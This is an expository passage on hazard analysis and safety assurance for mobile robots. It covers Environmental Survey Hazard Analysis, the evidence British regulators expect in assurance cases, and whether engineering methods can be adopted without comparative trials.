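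Researchers in Bristol developed a technique for analysing hazards that come from a mobile robot's surroundings. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, including Harper and Woodman, report several small trials of it from 2011 and 2012 in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014). The technique, now called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, gives analysts a list of guide-words for the kinds of thing a robot might meet, whether or not they relate to its task. For a robot waiter, these could include a hole in the floor, a child or a guide dog.

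Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) report in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that the technique had been applied only to small or partial problems, such as search and rescue and a guide robot for elderly people. Feedback from later workshops was mostly positive but anecdotal, and most participants were robotics researchers and students rather than safety engineers. These trials show that people can use the technique and like it, but not that it exposes more hazards than an ordinary brainstorming session would.

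Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that they have no proof that the guide-words cover everything. They hope to derive a new set from a formal classification of what exists in the world, which would turn part of a detection claim into a guarantee. The guarantee would cover categories, not individual hazards. For example, the category "moving objects" includes a bed that a porter is pulling backwards through the ward doors, but an analyst would still have to identify that specific hazard.

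### What regulators ask for

Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear safety, civil aviation and workplace safety, discussed robots at a workshop in Manchester in September 2024. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, list the evidence they would expect in an assurance case. It includes:

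- simulations, physical tests and trials in real conditions;
- a systematic hazard analysis, begun early in the design;
- explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings;
- evidence that a person can step in when needed;
- tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI.

The list also includes compliance with standards and evidence that developers considered several designs. Nearly all of it concerns the particular robot and the process its makers followed. It does not include evidence on whether the chosen type of hazard analysis finds more hazards than another type would. This omission is understandable because no single manufacturer could produce that evidence, but it leaves manufacturers with little reason to pay for research that could.

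Harper and Caleb-Solly want to argue that developers have reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", the standard in British safety law. As they interpret it, one way to meet this standard is to show that no better practicable means was available. To show this, a developer who chose one method of hazard analysis would need some idea of how well the alternatives work, but few researchers have made the necessary comparisons.

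### Accepting a method for good reasons

Engineers have long adopted methods without trials, because the methods made sense and the results seemed good. If a hospital required a controlled trial for every method, it would have almost none left. Habli and colleagues partly defend adopting methods without trials. They say that most safety activities, not only safety cases, have not been proven effective, and that there are many good reasons to think safety cases are worthwhile. They compare the question to whether face coverings slowed the spread of COVID-19, where waiting for perfect trials also had a downside.

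A good track record is weaker support than it looks. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case relied on one. Aviation software has an excellent track record, but Graydon and Holloway note that nobody has accurately measured how closely conformance to standards correlates with safety, and that standards that suited older systems may not suit more autonomous ones.

Reasoning alone can show that a design method delivers safety when someone can check every step from the method to the benefit. For example, if the premises of the corridor robot's stopping formula are true and the program follows the formula, the robot stops in time, and a comparison of 870 projects would add nothing to the proof. Reasoning is much less conclusive when the benefit depends on how people behave. Deducing a rule might make engineers think harder about doorways, or it might make them so confident in the proof that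 they stop looking for hazards. A trial with a few dozen engineers could help to show which is more common.
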